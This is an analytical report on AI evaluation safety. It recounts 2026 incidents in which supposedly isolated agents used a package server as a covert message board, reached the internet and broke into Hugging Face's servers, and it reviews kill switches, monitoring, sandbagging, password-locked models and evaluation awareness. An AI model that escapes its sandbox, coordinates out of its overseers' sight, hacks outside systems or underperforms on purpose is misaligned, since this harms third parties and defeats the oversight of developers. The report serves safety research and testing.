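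A fix can prevent further damage without undoing what has already happened. Replacing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but the thief still knows anything they read while it worked. Similarly, withdrawing a malicious software package from a public site doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

A change may also take effect only after the test has ended. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Codex agent alters an add-on that the user's text editor runs whenever someone saves a file. The usual list of changed files may not include the add-on, and the altered code would later run outside the sandbox. Testers could prevent this by deleting the whole environment, but Codex works in the user's own environment, which the user wants to keep.

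Whether a test's effects can be reversed depends mainly on limiting network access and human contact, because those limits keep the effects on machines the testers control. Limits on running time and the number of copies reduce how much can go wrong, but a single agent with a few minutes of internet access can send something that nobody can take back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its first statement about the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". The models could install software packages through a server inside the company but had no direct internet access. OpenAI also intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation.

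Both barriers had already failed in May, during training. The technical report begins with an agent whose spreadsheet task needed files it couldn't reach. On May 8 the agent tried and failed to get them through the package server, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents were using it to reach the internet.

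People at OpenAI noticed parts of this. In late May one team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed hacking evaluations on July 7, before the leaders of the response understood the significance of the message board.

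The next day, agents found new ways to exchange messages and get online. Some were stuck on ExploitGym tasks and began looking for the solutions, which they thought Hugging Face might have. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

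Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20. That was nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents first got around the block on internet access. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

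The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already worked out the answer their task required from published code. They kept going because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so it would have counted these answers as successful attacks. The containment failure therefore also made the measurement unreliable.

Cleaning up took far more than deleting virtual machines. Early on July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages. It then began rebuilding the affected group of computers and eventually removed the package server from that research environment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million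 and $15 million.

Agents could also use what an earlier evaluation had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found secret keys and code that previous agents had stored on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

The models had changed too. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the message board, but the agents that built a new one ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that agents in an earlier training run had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had rewarded this. It thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. Cleaning a server doesn't remove a habit from a model's weights, but restarting from an earlier checkpoint can. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

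### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back as far as April. The earliest breach may therefore have gone unnoticed for about three months. In one case, a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

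AISI found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* (2026). An attempted attack is not a breach, but the finding makes it harder to blame the problem on one company's models.

OpenAI had another incident on September 20, despite the tighter controls it had introduced in August. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the company's account. An agent was practising a search task in a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error let it send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

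But OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the agent, according to the title of Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Forlini says the company's August rules required staff to pause a run immediately if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the 30 minutes began with the alert, the run should have stopped after about 45 minutes, unless staff had at first dismissed the alert as a false alarm. Most of the delay came after a person had started looking. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

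There may be many more cases. 日本時事新聞 mentions a model in training that got around the access controls of a government statistics site and took data. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number is alleged in a lawsuit, and the incidents may not all have been break-ins.

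### Would smaller tests first have helped?

A short hacking test would probably have shown that the research model behind the July incident was very capable, but this might not have changed much. OpenAI was running its hacking evaluations to find the limits of such models, and a high score on a small test usually leads to a larger one. Phased testing would have required a pause only if OpenAI had decided beforehand which score should trigger one.

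The agents also first escaped during training, while working on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model takes huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one. A developer could restrict a checkpoint's output to four letters in a test while other copies of the same model run programs in training. Narrow early tests offer little protection unless the developer bounds training just as carefully.

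A small pilot of the July evaluation would have come closer to the actual problem. If OpenAI had run 20 agents for an hour each and had people read everything they did, the readers might have seen an agent leave a note on the package server. But the worst behaviour came from agents that reasoned for a very long time about tasks they couldn't solve and could draw on the discoveries of hundreds of others. A pilot would have had less of this long reasoning and fewer shared discoveries. Even if 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs showed the behaviour, 20 runs would have had only a 2% chance of revealing it. Research can also involve far more agents than any pilot would, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

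OpenAI already had the kind of warning a pilot might have given. Its staff had seen the message board in late May and again in June, but the evaluation continued. A rule requiring them to stop the run at the first sign of unauthorised internet access would probably have helped more than another test.

The main problem in the other incidents was configuration. Developers can't tell from a hacking score that someone has connected an evaluation to a real network by mistake. The score may indicate how likely a model is to find and exploit such a mistake, but the September agent was only practising search. Developers therefore have to test the container as well as the model.

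Some of these tests take little effort. Testers can have an ordinary program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside computer and check that it fails. They can also plant a fake password that raises an alarm if anyone uses it. Such checks might have caught some of the configuration errors, but not the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited in July.

OpenAI later had its strongest models attack the sandbox to look for unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A developer can test a sandbox this way with an existing model before putting a new one inside. But a much more capable model might find a way out that the older one missed, so sudden jumps in capability are a problem for testing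 the sandbox as well as for testing the model.

Smaller tests might have reduced the number of agents involved in July, especially if OpenAI had saved the unsolved tasks for last. They probably wouldn't have prevented the September incident or the incidents at Anthropic.

### What changed afterwards

On October 23, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Anthropic had taken the same step earlier that month, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*.

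Online browsing helps agents develop their skills, so OpenAI built an offline imitation of the internet with its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Agents can search and work together there without reaching live sites. This seems a good compromise between limiting risk and measuring what agents can do, because developers can reset the imitation after each test. It is less realistic than the internet, where pages change and strangers reply.

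On November 18 OpenAI described the three stages that its new safety reviews separate. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 lists what the company mainly relies on at each one:

- In research, the model trains and takes tests in isolated environments. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it says it can't yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on monitoring, and on classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests.
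- In external deployment, customers use the model. OpenAI adds investigations of suspicious use after the fact, and outside organisations test the most capable models before release.

Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get around restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

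This resembles staged probing, since OpenAI gives the model more freedom only after a review. But the review checks whether the model behaves well and the safeguards work, whereas most screening tests check whether the model lacks a dangerous ability. The review's focus makes sense for models that are clearly capable of hacking, because they won't score low enough on a screening test to be cleared. The move to internal deployment probably deserves the strictest review. Until then, developers can reset most of what the model touches, but afterwards it can send messages to employees and change code that other systems depend on. OpenAI calls this a major change in the risk.

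The company has also expanded its monitoring, which now covers all research use of frontier models. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. In September, an automatic stop would have removed the human decision that took most of the 2.5 hours.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity to its new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had studied closely, and it has said that it used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. The system may do worse on a new kind of escape.

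OpenAI has built a central system for stopping jobs, which it claims halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job needs permission each time it requests output from a model. Once someone cancels that permission, the system refuses further requests. If the system itself fails, it refuses all requests. Any job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the job is safe.

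CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start when the system receives the order to stop, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. The research program may also keep running without new output from the model, so a program the model had already launched might continue too unless something else stopped it.

Detecting a problem takes much longer than the 35 seconds needed to stop the agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds. They would take 90,000 actions in the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitoring was allowed for raising the alarm in September, and another 3,500 before the stop took effect, even if someone gave the order immediately. If the sandbox contains the actions' effects, OpenAI can delete the results of all 93,500, but if it doesn't, even one action could be irreversible.

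## When a low score on a small test hides a capability

A model that solves 5% of the tasks in a hacking test may simply be bad at hacking. But the testers may also have given it too little time or too few tools (weak elicitation), or it may have refused the tasks. It may have failed on purpose (sandbagging), or behaved differently because it recognised the test (evaluation awareness). To find out, testers can change one condition and run the test again:

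| Possible cause | What to change | Sign | What else could produce the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | More tokens, attempts or tools | The score keeps rising | Lucky guesses, if the model gets many attempts |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately, and use a version that rarely refuses | The score rises as refusals disappear | The extra training taught the model something |
| Sandbagging | Train briefly on a few correct solutions | A large jump from very little training | An honest model that had misunderstood the task |
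| Evaluation awareness | Make the same task look like real use | The score changes with the appearance | Ordinary sensitivity to wording |

The causes can also occur together. For example, a model might refuse a question because it looks like part of a safety test, and a model that hides an ability only during tests must first recognise that it is being tested.

### Too few tokens and too few attempts

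AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar methods improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training. Anthropic once planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in training computation. Weak elicitation can therefore hide more progress than a model would make between two such tests.

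Much of the recent evidence concerns how many tokens a model may use. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

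AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, like METR's but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work, so a limit on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed *The Last Ones*, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

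AISI still used the limit of 2.5 million for some comparisons, knowing that it understated what models could do. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their horizons. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but poorly suited to deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

The gains depend on the benchmark and on how generous the usual budget already is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. These are the average gains from raising the usual limit:

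| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Higher limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

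The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On the two software benchmarks, the usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, however, a token budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores, with gains that ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 if it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so these gains are realistic mainly for users who can recognise a correct answer, as hackers often can.

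A plot of the score against the number of tokens can reveal weak elicitation. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do any better, or it may have hit a time limit or lost track of its earlier work.

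Screening tests suffer most from weak elicitation because, to save resources, testers cut the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools and the time experts spend on prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls it an open question whether evaluations that use less computation count as good practice. It also warns that testers can overestimate a model by adapting their prompts too closely to the test questions.

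### Can a lower trigger make up for a weak test?

A developer might reply that an early test doesn't need to bring out everything a model can do, as long as the escalation trigger is low enough. AISI's illustration allows a rough check. Suppose the capability threshold is a 30% success rate with 50 million tokens, and a model at that level succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million. The developer runs the 2-million-token test and flags any model that succeeds even once. The developer would need 59 attempts, or at most 118 million tokens, for a 95% chance of catching the model. With 50 million tokens per attempt, nine attempts would be enough, but they could use up to 450 million.

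So the weak test would flag the model using about a quarter of the tokens. But it would also raise false alarms, since a model that succeeds on it only 1% of the time would have a 45% chance of being flagged.

The reply fails if the smaller budget leaves the model almost no chance of success. If its success rate with 2 million tokens were 0.1% instead of 5%, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts and 6 billion tokens, far more than the stronger test uses. If success were impossible within the limit, as complete runs of *The Last Ones* seem to have been below 30 million tokens, no trigger would be low enough. The developer would have to use easier tasks or give partial credit. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of that attack with 10 million tokens, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o, an older model. The short test could therefore measure progress even though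 the model couldn't complete the attack within the limit.

A low trigger also requires the developer to know how much the weak test understates ability, and that amount is changing because newer models make better use of large token budgets. Over the past year, the time horizons AISI measured for the best models rose about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that bases its safety margin on small tests of older models could therefore underestimate both what a new model can do and how fast models are improving.

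For hacking, the savings from short tests may not be worth this uncertainty. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The total grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but a developer could still add a few long runs to its screening test. Containment is a stronger reason to keep early tests short.

### Refusals counted as failures

Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of the questions on a dangerous subject but refuses nine out of ten. If the scoring program counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores only 6%. Refusals are usually easy to spot, so testers can avoid this error by counting them separately. The score on the remaining questions may still mislead, because the refusals probably aren't random.

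*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures willingness and ability separately, then multiplies them. Willingness is how often a model responds to dangerous questions, and ability is how well it does on harmless questions that require similar knowledge. In the two model families studied, the gap between what models did with their safeguards and what they could do without them grew with model size. If this holds more widely, counting refusals as inability hides more capability in larger models. The ability estimate is imperfect because a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place.

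Developers often test a version of the model that rarely refuses, but training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests also fell. Testers should therefore check that the altered model still does well on unrelated tasks before they treat its low score as evidence of inability.

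The narrowest tests can hide refusals. If a model can output only A, B, C or D, it can't say that it declines to answer, and the letter it picks may not reflect what it knows. Adding a fifth letter for "I won't answer" would keep the test almost as narrow and show testers how often the model declines.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers study sandbagging with models they have made underperform, so they know what each model can really do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard methods: instructing an ordinary model to do badly, or training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. With the second method, researchers can use the password to confirm the ability is still there.

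*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a small number of good solutions was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even if the solutions covered only a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed on its most strongly locked models, while 10 to 100 steps of training on correct examples restored the ability.

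Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test, and a second team had to identify them. The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging the three that weren't underperforming. After the researchers allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly.

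A single correct solution from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. In the game, the team recognised one of them, Cedar, this way. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test where Oak, the other model, underperformed, but the researchers confirmed afterwards that it would have worked. Honest models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging.

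The size of the improvement can also mislead. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain came from something other than removing the sandbagging. In a game of noughts and crosses, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Testers should check the trained model on tasks it can't solve just by repeating a solution from its training.

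Changing the prompt did not reliably recover the models' performance, and training them not to refuse improved neither sandbagging model. Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, gained 17 points on the hacking test after training on a solution to a science question. Oak underperformed only on the hacking test, and training on solutions from other tests hardly helped it there. Oak's result contrasts with the 2024 finding that solutions from a narrow range of tasks are often enough. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding one particular ability probably needs to train it on solutions to tasks that use that ability.

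Training a model on correct solutions is easy for multiple-choice questions and much harder for an attack that takes an expert several days, because someone has to produce the solution first. One alternative is to intervene in the model's internal workings using a reference model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven password-locked models, this worked as well as training. On programming tasks, it worked for models that specialise in code but was fragile on a general reasoning model, whose answers also became less fluent.

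We don't know how far these results carry over to models that nobody has trained to hide anything. A password lock may be a fairly superficial habit that brief training removes. A model that hid an ability in order to pursue its own aims might resist training or adapt to it, though its written reasoning might reveal the deception. Taylor and colleagues' models had already learned when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same base model.

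Even so, brief training seems a good addition to a screening test. It can bring out abilities that a model is hiding as well as those the testers have failed to elicit, and the testers don't need to know which is the case. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for this reason, although their attempts at detection had poor results.

### When a model recognises the test

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model questions about whether it was being tested, each paired with opposite answers, and recorded its internal activity for both. The average difference gave them a direction in that activity, which they used to score how much other prompts resembled a test. When they compared a prompt from a test with one from real use, the test prompt scored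 higher about 82% of the time, whereas ranking by prompt length alone gave the right order 58% of the time.

The researchers then applied the measure to four collections of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one collection as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. But it also misclassified some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it probably responds partly to style.

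A model may distinguish tests from real use internally without changing its answers because of it. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding text that suggested real use to the prompt recovered 83% of the loss, bringing accuracy to about 51%. But altering the model's activity along the directions they had measured recovered less than 5%. The added text may have worked partly by weakening the original instruction.

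The score of 15.6% was itself suspicious because the questions have four options, so random guessing would give about 25%. A model that does much worse than that can probably identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Testers can check for this with no extra effort, but they can't rely on it. Taylor and colleagues' second team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers.

Models have also begun to mention tests without any prompting. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such remarks in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and stronger signs in OpenAI's o3. By early 2026, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research had given Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment. Rates based on what models write are likely to be too low, because a model can recognise a test without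 saying so.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise it, whether or not it is being tested. Metagaming increased during some of the capability training for o3 and later models, and it appeared in both capability and alignment tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

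A model's beliefs about what a test measures can make the model look worse as well as better. In late 2026 OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and those beliefs seemed to explain part of the difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

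A capability test may be less vulnerable, since training usually rewards models for high scores, and a model that recognises the test may try harder. Recognising the test would lower its score only if the model also had some reason to do badly, such as a habit of refusing anything that looks like a safety test. In all the sandbagging experiments described above, researchers had either instructed or trained the model to underperform, so the results show that testers can be fooled but don't measure how often ordinary models try to fool them.

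### Whether several tests help

A sequence of tests lets developers compare scores and notice inconsistencies. A model might answer expert questions about network security but fail simple hacking exercises, or suddenly do worse than an earlier checkpoint. General benchmarks are especially useful as a first step because a model that hid its general ability would look like a failed training run, and its developers would investigate. If it hid only its hacking ability, as Oak did, developers could still decide to test it more closely because of its good general scores, and the poor hacking result would then stand out.

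But models have uneven abilities for reasons other than sandbagging, and comparing many scores produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Mistaken expectations about a model can add to the problem. In Taylor and colleagues' game, an honest model called Yew was a small, ordinary model with extra layers that did nothing. The second team thought it was larger and found its poor performance suspicious. An inconsistent score is therefore a good reason to run a stronger test, but weak evidence of sandbagging.

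Testing in stages can also make this error more likely, because the first tests may be the easiest to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their measure classified as tests often had more structure and formatting than those it classified as real use. A list of questions with lettered answers looks very much like a test, and it is also one of the safest tests to run. A developer who starts with the most tightly bounded tests may therefore be starting with those most prone to this error.

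More realistic tests can help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models take traditional tests for tests much more often than they do real conversations, but take replayed conversations for tests about as often as real ones. When a task involves tools, though, OpenAI has to simulate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can show the model that the setting is artificial. Connecting the model to real systems would avoid this problem, but the model would no longer be contained.

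Further stages add little protection against missing a capability if the same cause, such as a small token budget, lowers the score at each one. Testers should therefore vary the conditions from the first stage, for instance by giving some tasks a large token budget and repeating others after briefly training the model.

Fully assessing a random sample of the cleared models would show how often the first stage misses a dangerous capability, but this is slow. In the earlier example with 20 models, about 1.4% of the cleared models had the capability, so a developer would need about 73 full assessments on average to find one. A developer can check the test more quickly by including password-locked models as positive controls, without telling the testers which models they are. The result may be too optimistic if real sandbagging is harder to remove, but a test that misses even these models is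 clearly too weak.
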